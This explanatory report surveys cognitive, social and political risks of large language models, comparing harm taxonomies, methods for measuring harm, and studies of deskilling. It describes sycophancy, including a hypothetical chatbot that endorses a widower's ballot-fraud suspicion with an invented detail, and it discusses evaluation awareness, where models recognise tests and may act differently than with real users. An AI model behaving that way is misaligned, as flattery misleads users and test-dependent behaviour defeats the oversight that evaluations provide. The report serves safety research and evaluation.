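# Cognitive, social and political safety risks of large language models and how they are assessed

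## What these risks are and how they have been classified

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are built on LLMs. People ask these chatbots for advice, company and facts, and some are harmed by the conversations. Others are harmed by text that someone else used an LLM to write, or by decisions that an institution left to an LLM.

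Cognitive risks are risks to a person's skills, reasoning, beliefs or grasp of reality. For example, a student who has a chatbot plan every essay may never learn to plan one. Social risks are risks to relationships, the fair treatment of groups or the variety of human expression, as when a program ranks women's job applications below equally good ones from men. Political risks are risks to how citizens form opinions, get civic information, vote or hold power to account, as when a chatbot gives a voter the wrong polling date. This report does not cover weapons, cyberattacks or the loss of human control over AI, which have their own literature.

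### How an LLM comes to answer as it does

A language model represents a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, as Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, explain. A chatbot's model works through a text one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, a sampling step draws one of them, and the process repeats with the longer text. The probability of the whole text is the product of the steps:

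p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

This formula has no term for truth. "Birds can fly" and "birds cannot fly" have almost the same wording, and a false sentence is probable if people write it often. Weidinger and colleagues trace part of the misinformation problem to this structure, and they doubted that larger models alone would solve it.

A model at this stage continues text but does not yet work well as an assistant. Developers shape how it answers through post-training. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people first write model answers for the LLM to imitate. Raters then compare several answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give each answer a score r, such that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B rises with r(A) − r(B). Finally,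 the developers adjust the LLM until its answers earn high scores, usually with a penalty for diverging too far from its starting version. *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) describes later variants such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which relies on written principles for much of the judging, and Direct Preference Optimization, which does not use a separate reward model.

The score reflects what raters liked, which is often a fair proxy for a good answer. But a rater who enjoys agreement will reward it, and that preference then affects the responses every user gets. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) notes that raters' demographics rarely match those of the wider population, and that merging their labels into a single verdict can hide the views of minority raters on sensitive topics.

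### How many people this concerns

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in early November 2026, up 200 million from two months earlier, according to an interview with OpenAI's Adam Fry summarized in ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026). More than half of active users mainly use a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, but the surveys below are all American.

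*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found in May 2026 that 65% of US adults had used an LLM in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. The Pew Research Center found a lower figure, with 49% of US adults using chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). Differences in sampling and wording may explain the gap, since a person can use an LLM inside another product without thinking of it as a chatbot.

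Much of what people want from chatbots is advice. *What ChatGPT Users Want* reports that OpenAI and a Harvard economist classified ChatGPT conversations in 2025 and found that 28.3% sought guidance, 28.1% help with writing and 21.3% information. Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found that nearly all people who use chatbots for health information call it helpful, though that does not mean it is accurate.

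About 27% of US adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social interactions with AI, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026). *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026) reports that more Americans think chatbots hurt people who use them for social and mental health support than think they help.

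Use of LLMs for news is harder to measure. Fry estimated that ChatGPT's search-like queries amount to about 20% of Google's volume, but that figure includes questions about finance, health and other topics as well as news. LLM text also reaches people who never open a chatbot. *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) reports that 60% of US adults read AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries in Google's search results.

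### What a taxonomy sorts by

Researchers build taxonomies of possible harms by collecting harms from workshops, earlier papers and news reports, merging duplicates and sorting the resulting list under headings. The taxonomies differ mostly because researchers sort by different criteria.

The earlier example of the wrong polling date can be classified in four ways. The kind of harm is misinformation. The cause could be a model error, misuse by a campaign that wanted certain voters to stay at home, or ordinary use, in which a busy person trusted a confident answer and did not check it. The victim is the voter who misses the election and, if it happens often enough, the whole electorate, including people who have never used a chatbot. The fault may arise in training, if the data contains outdated text, or only after release, if the election office changes the date. All of these descriptions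 are correct, but they point to different remedies, and a taxonomy has to put one of them first.

### The DeepMind lists of 2021 to 2023

The list that most later work builds on came from the AI company DeepMind. In Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, the count is 21 risks in six areas:

- Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity: social stereotypes and unfair discrimination, exclusionary norms (a "family" is always a married man and woman with children), toxic language, and worse performance for some social groups.
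- Information hazards: leaks of private information, correct guesses at private information, and leaks or guesses of other sensitive material such as trade secrets.
- Misinformation harms: false or misleading information, material harm from it in fields such as medicine or law, and advice that leads users into unethical or illegal acts.
- Malicious uses: cheaper disinformation, fraud and impersonation, code for cyberattacks or weapons, and illegitimate surveillance and censorship.
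- Human-computer interaction harms: overreliance on systems that seem human, exploitation of users' trust to obtain private information, and stereotypes built into the product, such as an assistant that is female by default.
- Automation, access and environmental harms: the environmental cost of running models, inequality and worse jobs, damage to creative economies, and unequal access to the benefits.

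The headings classify risks by different criteria. Discrimination and misinformation are defined by content, malicious use by intent, and human-computer interaction by setting. A false rumor can therefore fall under misinformation, malicious use or human-computer interaction, depending on who asked for it and how it reached the reader.

Weidinger and colleagues left out harms that arise in training a model, such as poor working conditions for the people who label data, and risks that depended on capabilities several years away. They also did not weigh benefits, so their list cannot be used to judge whether a model does more harm than good.

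From the start, the team marked each risk as either "observed" or "anticipated". In the 2022 version, stereotypes, leaks of private data and false statements counted as observed, while overreliance on humanlike chatbots and manipulation through conversation were only anticipated. ChatGPT came out that November. By May 2026, 39% of the LLM users whom Rainie and Anderson surveyed said they were growing overly dependent on LLMs for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 22% said they had felt manipulated. These self-reports may overstate or understate what happened, but they are much more than forecasts.

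In 2023 Weidinger and colleagues revised the scheme and extended it to images, audio and video. They kept six areas, but made an important change to the fifth, renaming it "human autonomy and integrity harms" to describe what a person could lose rather than a setting. This area gained an entry for persuasion and manipulation, and its entry for overreliance covered both emotional and material dependence. For manipulation, the revision cited a real case in which an assistant persuaded someone to harm themselves. Its example for overreliance, the decay of critical thinking through too much use, was still hypothetical. The revision also added the erosion of trust in public information and the pollution of shared sources such as Wikimedia, both of which can hurt people who have never used a model. It no longer had an entry for surveillance and censorship, which the 2021 list had included.

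### Two attempts to gather everything

By 2024 there were dozens of such lists, and they used the same words for different things. "Privacy" could mean that a model leaks its training data or that a government watches its citizens. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) set out to reconcile the lists in *The AI Risk Repository*. The MIT-based repository has since grown, and the version published in the journal *Patterns* in 2026 holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

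The team's searches found 17,288 records. The team screened 7,945 of them, using software that ranked records by likely relevance and indicated when to stop, and kept 43 documents. It added 31 more that experts suggested. To build its categories, the team started with an existing taxonomy, tried to sort the collected risks into it, and changed it wherever risks did not fit. It repeated this process to produce a second taxonomy, so each risk can be classified under both.

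The causal taxonomy classifies risks by their cause (a human, an AI system, or some mixture), whether the outcome was intended, and whether the risk occurs before or after release. Existing frameworks attribute 42% of risks to AI systems and 38% to human decisions, and they place 62% after release and 13% before. The domain taxonomy, which grew out of the DeepMind list, sorts risks by type of harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The average framework covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covers 20.

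These percentages measure how often papers mention each risk, not how often it causes harm, so a risk that fifty papers mention may be rarer than one that three papers mention.

Chen and colleagues based their classification on studies of harms instead of existing lists. They searched for work published between January 2021 and June 2025, narrowed 1,986 records to 200 studies, and grouped the harms roughly by stage of a model's life cycle: harms before deployment, harms in direct output, misuse, societal and systemic harms, and harms in downstream applications such as schools and hospitals. (Misuse is a cause of harm, so this scheme also mixes causes with other principles of classification.) About 60% of the studies dealt with direct output, such as bias and false statements, about half with misuse, about 30% with effects on society, and about 25% with particular fields of application; some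 studies fell into more than one group. Most of the evidence was therefore about what models produce, and less of it was about how people are then affected.

The table sorts each taxonomy's entries into the three kinds of risk. The last column lists harms without a separate heading, though a broader heading may cover them. In the table, sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users beyond what is accurate or warranted, and political slant is a systematic tilt in a model's answers toward one side of a contested question.

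| Taxonomy | Cognitive | Social | Political | No heading of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2021–22 | False information; bad medical or legal advice; overreliance | Stereotypes; exclusionary norms; toxic language; worse performance for some groups | Cheaper disinformation; surveillance and censorship | Sycophancy; loss of skills; emotional dependence; political slant |
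| Weidinger and colleagues, 2023 | False beliefs; manipulation; overreliance, including loss of skills | Unfair representation; unequal performance; emotional dependence (under overreliance) | Influence operations; erosion of trust in public information | Sycophancy; surveillance and censorship |
| Slattery and colleagues | False information; overreliance; loss of human agency | Discrimination; unequal performance; weaker social ties (under overreliance); cultural sameness (under devaluation of human effort) | Disinformation and surveillance; loss of a shared reality; concentration of power | Sycophancy; political slant |
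| Chen and colleagues | Factual errors; overconfident answers; erosion of critical thinking | Stereotyping; cultural misrepresentation; marginalized minority views | Manipulated information; amplified political bias; degraded public debate | Sycophancy; emotional dependence |

None of the four classifications has a heading for sycophancy, probably because it is more a manner of answering than a type of content. A flattering reply can be polite, inoffensive and even true, so it does not fit headings based on what a text contains or what a malicious person wanted from it.

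### One conversation, several headings

Suppose a widower who lives alone talks to a chatbot every evening. One night he writes that officials throw away postal ballots from his part of town. The chatbot replies that his suspicion makes sense and adds a baseless supporting detail. It keeps agreeing for weeks. He stops calling his daughter, who thinks the story is nonsense, and on election day he stays home because he believes officials would throw his vote away.

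A single event can cause cognitive, social and political harm, as when a man comes to hold a false belief, loses touch with his daughter and gives up his vote.

Under the 2023 scheme of Weidinger and colleagues, the invented detail is a misinformation harm, as the spread of a false belief, and the nightly reliance is a human autonomy and integrity harm, as overreliance. It is debatable whether manipulation applies, because it is defined as pushing people to act against their will, and he went along gladly. The estrangement from his daughter doesn't clearly fit any category.

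The scheme of Slattery and colleagues first classifies the event by its cause, which is the AI system or perhaps the interaction between it and the man. Nobody intended the outcome, and it happened after release, although its origin was before release if the chatbot became so compliant because raters liked agreement. The scheme also classifies the event by domain, under false or misleading information and under overreliance, whose description mentions weakened social ties.

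If a political campaign had built the chatbot to keep its opponents' supporters at home, the cause would be classified as human, the outcome as intended and the domain as disinformation and influence at scale. The man would still hold the same belief, stay silent toward his daughter and not vote.

### What a list can and cannot do

Critics object first to this overlap. If one event belongs under several headings, adding up the counts will include it more than once, and two people may file the same event differently. Slattery and colleagues concede that their domains are not mutually exclusive, and they have not tested whether outsiders would sort new risks the same way. This is a serious weakness for counting incidents, but it matters much less for making sure that no harm is forgotten, since a harm listed under two headings is hard to overlook.

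The lack of any ranking is a more serious problem. The MIT repository gives neither the likelihood nor the severity of its risks, and Chen and colleagues put the frequency of harms beyond the scope of their review. They do explain why both likelihood and severity are needed. Fatal advice from a medical chatbot would be severe but rare, while students who let ChatGPT do their homework suffer a small but widespread harm, and a bare list gives the two equal space. Risk also depends on context. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) points out that a tendency to produce falsehoods may be a high risk when someone asks for political information and a low one when someone wants a short story. On that view, a general taxonomy is useful for surveying risks but too broad for judging a particular product.

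Defenders reply that a list of risks shows which ones nobody has tested. Weidinger and colleagues used theirs this way. They gathered the safety tests for generative AI that they knew of up to October 2023 and matched each to a harm area. They found 83 tests for representation harms, but these covered only a small part of the area. Fourteen of them (17%) dealt with bias about binary gender and occupation, and six of those covered nothing else. Tests were especially scarce for information and safety harms, socioeconomic harms, and harms to human autonomy, which include manipulation and overreliance. Most tests examined a model's output in isolation, and few covered its users or its effects on society.

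The reply gives a good reason to use the list as a checklist, which is also how Slattery and colleagues suggest that companies use their 24 subdomains, and it leaves the ranking of risks to other methods. But a checklist can reveal a missing test only for a harm it lists. An evaluator could work through every heading in the table's four taxonomies without checking whether the model tells people what they want to hear.

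## How the harms are measured

For any harm on these lists, an evaluator can ask whether a model can produce the harmful behavior, whether it does so in ordinary use, and whether that hurts people. In the example of the widower and the postal ballots, a tester can answer the first question by typing in his suspicion and reading the reply. Finding out how often such replies occur requires looking at real conversations, and finding out whether they kept anyone from voting requires studying voters. The answers can differ, because a model may fail a test on a prompt that nobody writes, and people may be unaffected by a bad answer that they see every day.

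| Method | Input | Output | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of single prompts | A fixed set of prompts | Share of answers that fail | Can the model do it? |
| Simulated long conversation | A scenario and a simulated user | Scored transcripts | Can the model do it over many turns? |
| Automated judge | Answers and a scoring rule | Labels or scores | None alone; it does the scoring for other methods |
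| Usage analysis | Real conversations | Frequency of a behavior | Does it do it in use? |
| Randomized experiment | People in groups formed by chance | Difference in outcome between groups | Does it hurt people within the time of the study? |
| Study over months | The same people at several dates | Change over time | Does it hurt people slowly? |
| Surveys and case records | People's own accounts, chat logs, court files | Share who report a harm; detailed histories | Do people report harm, and how did it come about? |

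### Benchmarks of single prompts

The tester sends each prompt to the model, scores each answer as a pass or a failure, and reports the share of failures. If k of n answers fail, the rate is p = k/n. A rough 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the test, is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

A model that endorses a false claim in 30 of 200 answers has a failure rate of 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 20%. Another model with a rate of 18% is therefore not clearly worse. The formula for this interval is unreliable near zero, so a different rule is used there. Under that rule, a model with no failures in 1,000 answers could still have a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical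 tests to compare results.

A benchmark has what psychologists call construct validity if its prompts measure the harm in its name. Even a narrow interval does not establish this. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked it by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and comparing the rankings. If two benchmarks both measure bias, a model that ranks well on one should rank well on the other. The correlations between safety benchmarks with the same label were often weak and sometimes negative.

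One of their cases is BBQ, a widely used test of social bias. A typical item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model may pick John, but so may a model that reasons badly. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy matched rankings on reasoning tests more closely than rankings on other bias tests. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model. Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the weakly correlated benchmarks are badly made, since "bias" may cover several separate things. If it does, however, no single score can measure them all.

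Pass-or-fail scoring does not record how severe a failure is. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates, and that just 36 distinguished levels of severity.

The number of failures in use also depends on how often people write such prompts, so Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate by that frequency. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm prompts and 4.9% of hate prompts in one benchmark. In WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, about 5 of every 10,000 requests involved self-harm and about 14 involved hate. Multiplying gives an estimated 1.1 self-harm failures and 6.9 hate failures per 100,000 requests, a sixfold difference, compared with a twofold difference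 in the benchmark.

This calculation assumes that test prompts are about as hard as real ones, but testers often pick harder ones on purpose. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) cautions that the company chose its test cases because they were likely to produce bad answers, and that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

### Simulated conversations and models that notice them

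Yu and colleagues found that 68% of the benchmarks used single exchanges. Yet OpenAI noted in 2026 that signs of risk can be subtle and spread across many messages. Simulated conversations address this by using three models. An auditor model plays the user according to a scenario, for example a man who grows more suspicious of election officials over thirty messages. The target model responds, and a judge model scores the transcript. The main weakness of this method is that the simulated user may be more patient and articulate than a person in distress.

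Judges in such setups follow written rules. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reproduces a rubric from Petri, an open-source auditing tool, for scoring the target model's awareness of being tested. The judge gives 10 out of 10 if the target states outright that it is being tested and gives its reasons, and at least 7 if it remarks that it is role-playing. Before giving any score above 1, the judge must confirm that the auditor had not already revealed the test.

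A model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would with a real user, so testers check whether models can tell the two apart. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. Within each company's family, the newest model did best. At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from every kind of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. A test about loneliness or elections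 need not contain such cues, so models may recognize tests for the harms in this report less often.

Recognizing a test when asked is also different from acting on it. Li and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound, because a model that cannot recognize a test when asked is unlikely to do so spontaneously. A model's failure to mention a test is weak evidence that it is unaware of being tested. The developer of the Beam model compares how often the model mentions being tested in safety tests and in real traffic, but concedes in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that a model can be aware without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) supports this caveat, finding that in all six models studied, internal activations differed enough between test and real prompts for a simple classifier to separate them.

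Williams and colleagues avoided much of the problem by replaying real conversations. They cut each one off after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the failures. When the rate of a misbehavior later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays had predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. The replay method's worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21. The method is also limited for social harms that develop slowly, because it regenerates a single reply and cannot show how the user would have reacted.

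### Automated judges

People cannot read a million answers, so most large studies leave the scoring to an automated judge, which receives an answer and a rule and returns a label. Researchers check it against human labels on a sample. Plain agreement flatters a judge when failures are rare, since a judge that never flags anything will agree with the humans most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

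κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a judge and a human each flag 10 of 100 answers, but only 5 are the same ones. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 that neither flagged, or 90% of the answers. By chance they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the most there could be, which here gives 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Kappa can be much higher for one label than for another in the same study. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on chat histories that people in four countries donated, reports kappas of 0.90 and 0.51 for two labeling tasks on its Indian sample.

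Human labels are uncertain. Mental health clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. If half the replies were bad, 74% agreement would give a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only 0.48. Small samples add to the uncertainty. In Yu and colleagues' test of adolescent mental health conversations, the judge matched an expert on 77% of 30 items, with a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 92%.

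A problem that is harder to fix is that judges make the same mistakes as the models they score. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. A judge that shares a model's mistake marks it as correct, so judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy.

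These studies used questions with known answers, and the danger may be greater for questions without them. A judge whose training rewarded agreement could easily misclassify flattery as kindness. Adding a second judge does not help much, because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge. Desai and colleagues found that the use of an LLM judge was a better predictor of which benchmarks ranked models alike than the concept the benchmarks were supposed to measure. Kim and colleagues recommend checking every pairing of judge and model against true labels, which is expensive but hard to avoid.

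### Usage analysis and the rare-event problem

Usage analysis applies a classifier, often an automated judge, to real conversations and counts what the classifier flags. It is the most direct way to find out what models do in use. But serious harms are rare, so even a good classifier produces misleading counts.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000,000 conversations, 1 in 1,000 is harmful. The classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones (its sensitivity) and passes 99% of the rest (its specificity), so it wrongly flags the other 1%.

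| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags, about 8%, are correct. Reporting the raw share flagged as the rate would give 1.089%, almost eleven times the true figure. OpenAI compares its own search for signs of psychosis or suicidal intent to screening for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

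The true rate is recoverable if the error rates are known. Flags come from two sources, so

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089/0.89 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. The formula comes from Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work on medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to automated judges and adds a confidence interval that allows for error in both the human-labeled sample and the test itself. It also shows that the bias can go in either direction. A judge that recognizes 90% of good answers and 70% of bad ones overstates the share of good answers when the true share is below 75%, and understates it when the true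 share is above 75%.

When a harm is rare, a small error in the estimated specificity can greatly change the corrected rate. If the researchers in the example had estimated specificity at 98.95% instead of 99%, the formula would give 0.44 per 1,000, less than half the true rate. At 98.9%, it would give a negative rate. To know specificity to within 0.05 percentage points, they would need people to label about 150,000 harmless conversations. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the formula also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. Researchers who reuse error rates from an old model for a new one also assume that the judge errs in the same way on both models.

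Checking the flags a second time helps more. A second classifier with the same error rates but independent errors would keep 810 true flags and about 100 false ones, so 89% of the remaining flags would be correct. Because automated judges tend to share errors, human reviewers are a safer second stage. Reviewers who see only flagged conversations still cannot find the 100 harmful ones among the 989,110 that were not flagged. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a judge with low sensitivity flags nothing. A count of zero from such a judge is not evidence that the true rate is low.

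### Experiments with people

A chat log ends when the user closes the app, so it rarely shows what happened to the person afterward. Comparing users with non-users doesn't show whether chatbots cause harm either, because lonely people may seek out chatbots and would be lonelier anyway. Researchers can avoid this problem with a randomized experiment, in which they assign people by chance to use a chatbot or do something else, then compare outcomes. The result depends heavily on the alternative, since a chatbot may look harmful compared with a human tutor but not compared with a web search.

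Suppose 200 people talk to a chatbot about an election rumor and 200 read a neutral text, and afterwards 50% and 40% believe the rumor. Researchers could report the result in several ways:

- The difference is 10 percentage points. Its 95% interval is 10 ± 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/200 + 0.4 × 0.6/200), or roughly 0 to 20 points.
- The relative increase is 25%, since 50 is a quarter more than 40.
- The odds ratio compares believers to non-believers in each group: (0.5/0.5)/(0.4/0.6) = 1.5.

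That odds ratio corresponds to a 25% increase in the likelihood of belief, though a headline might misreport it as 50%. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of probabilities only when the outcome is rare in both groups.

For outcomes on a scale, such as a test score, researchers use a standardized difference, Cohen's d, to compare studies that used different scales:

d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / standard deviation

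The standard deviation here combines the spread within each of the two groups. For groups of equal size it is √((s₁² + s₂²)/2), where s₁ and s₂ are the groups' standard deviations. If students who studied with a chatbot average 66 points on a later exam, the others average 70 and the standard deviation is 10, then d is (66 − 70)/10 = −0.4. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average student without a chatbot would do better than about 66% of those who had one. Whether a gap of that size matters depends on the exam and on whether the gap lasts.

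### Slow harms and unusual volunteers

Loss of skill or withdrawal from friends may take years to develop, while most experiments are much shorter. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) uses data from 110 participants who talked to a chatbot weekly for four weeks, which is longer than a typical laboratory study. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, a simple two-group experiment needs about 16/d² people per group. If a harm grows by 0.02 standard deviations a month, that means 40,000 people per group after one month and about 280 after a year, when d has reached 0.24. A short study that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence against a slow harm. Longer studies lose participants, and if the people who do worst drop out first, those who remain look healthier than the full group would.

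Researchers can also study months or years of chatbot use through old chat logs, but they need users to share them. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses ChatGPT or Gemini histories that a data company paid people to share. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people donated their histories, and 60% of participants preferred AI tools to search engines for finding information. People who share their logs may use chatbots more than most people do, but they may also withhold their most painful conversations, so the bias could go in either direction. Filtering narrows the sample further. *When Chatbots Accommodate* kept 145 of 553 donated companion-chatbot transcripts after removing very short ones and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity.

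Surveys can reach a more representative group, but they record only what people notice and are willing to admit. Rainie and Anderson asked LLM users whether they had felt manipulated, but someone a chatbot had manipulated might well answer no because they hadn't noticed.

A full chat log from a person who came to harm can show, message by message, how a conversation went wrong. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) had to rely on self-reported cases gathered through channels with limited public reach. Such records can establish that a harm occurs and suggest how, but they can't be used to estimate how often it occurs, because nobody knows how many similar conversations ended well.

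### Who holds the usage data

The companies that sell the models hold the best evidence on ordinary use. Microsoft researchers, in *Working with AI* (2025), call such data "usually proprietary and opaque". A company that analyzes its own logs chooses how to define harm, which classifier to use and which results to publish. For instance, OpenAI's 2025 post estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but it doesn't give the classifier's sensitivity or specificity, which outsiders would need to correct the figure for classification errors.

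Privacy is a good reason for companies to withhold raw conversations, but a much weaker one for withholding a classifier's error rates. The donated conversations in *How People Use ChatGPT* will not be published, because a combination of life events can identify a person even without a name. Academics will instead be able to apply for part of the data under an agreement that forbids re-identification.

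Outside researchers have some ways to study chats without getting them from the companies. Under Article 15 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, people can demand their own chat histories and then donate them, which is how *Bowling with ChatGPT* got its data. Researchers can also use public collections such as WildChat. When Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat conversations, their forecasts of misbehavior were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were still informative, at least for OpenAI's models, whose predecessors produced those conversations. The delusional spirals study recommends that companies share anonymized records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers and health authorities.

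European law may soon give researchers another way to obtain data. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. Its search function now faces duties on risk assessment, independent audits and data access (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). Data access includes access for vetted researchers who study systemic risks, according to Search Engine Journal, and the law firm Slaughter and May gives January 2027 as the deadline for compliance. However, the designation covers ChatGPT's retrieval of information but not its conversations (Stan, 2026, *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*). On that reading, researchers could request data on how ChatGPT answers a search about polling dates, but might have no right to data on a lonely user's conversations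 with it.

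## Loss of skills and unquestioning acceptance of answers

Cognitive offloading means handing part of a mental task to an outside aid, such as a shopping list, a calculator or a chatbot. It is usually harmless, but if a learner hands over the practice that builds a skill, the skill does not develop, even when every answer is correct. A different harm arises when a model is wrong and people accept its answer without checking, because they then adopt its error. This can happen to experts as easily as to beginners.

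More accurate models reduce the harm from unchecked errors, but they do not prevent the loss of skills and may make it worse, since people have little reason to work through a problem themselves when a tool is nearly always right. A lack of skill also makes the remaining errors harder to catch. For example, a programmer who never learned to read code cannot spot a bug in code that a model wrote.

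Learning depends on which part of the work a person gives away. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) distinguish a student who asks how to approach a problem, and so still does the exercise, from one who asks for the complete solution, which they call answer offloading. Parts of practice such as recalling a rule or finding one's own mistake feel like a struggle but often make learning last, and psychologists call them "desirable difficulties".

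### Why people do not notice

Someone who works with an LLM sees good results and takes them as a sign of progress. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, separates the output a person produces with the tool from the change in what the person can do without it:

ΔK = K₁ − K₀

Here K₀ and K₁ are unaided ability before and after a period of use. A finished essay or program reveals neither.

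*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, August 2026) measured how much AI help can make people seem more skilled than they are. In a logic-puzzle experiment, 124 adults arranged six objects to satisfy five rules, first alone, then with optional help for some participants, then alone again. The help came from a simulated AI that was always right and revealed the position of one object per request. Predicting final performance from the middle phase overestimated the people who had asked for help by 0.22 correct objects per minute and underestimated the others by 0.15.

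Learners misjudge themselves in the same way. Maier and colleagues point out that a fluent explanation can make people feel they understand a method they have never applied. The November 2026 edition of *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford, reports that students in several trials rated their experience with AI more highly although they had learned no more.

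Unchecked errors are also hard to notice because AI, in the words of psychologist Steven Shaw, "speaks with confidence, carries few markers of doubt" (quoted in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially*, 2026). A doctor or lawyer who is unsure often shows it, and the client then asks further questions. With AI, the user learns that an answer was false only if something goes visibly wrong later.

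### Performance after the AI is gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, everyone worked through 15 fraction problems, and one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the right result. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Pay did not depend on correct answers, and participants could skip any problem.

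| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gap in experiment 1 is probably inflated. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group who could not do fractions could pass this filter by copying answers. This rule and a simple attention check excluded 43 of 163 people from the control group but only 6 of 191 from the AI group, so the control group lost many of its weakest members. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this flaw. In experiment 2, they screened both groups with a pretest without AI. Exclusion rates were nearly equal, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage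 points to 6.

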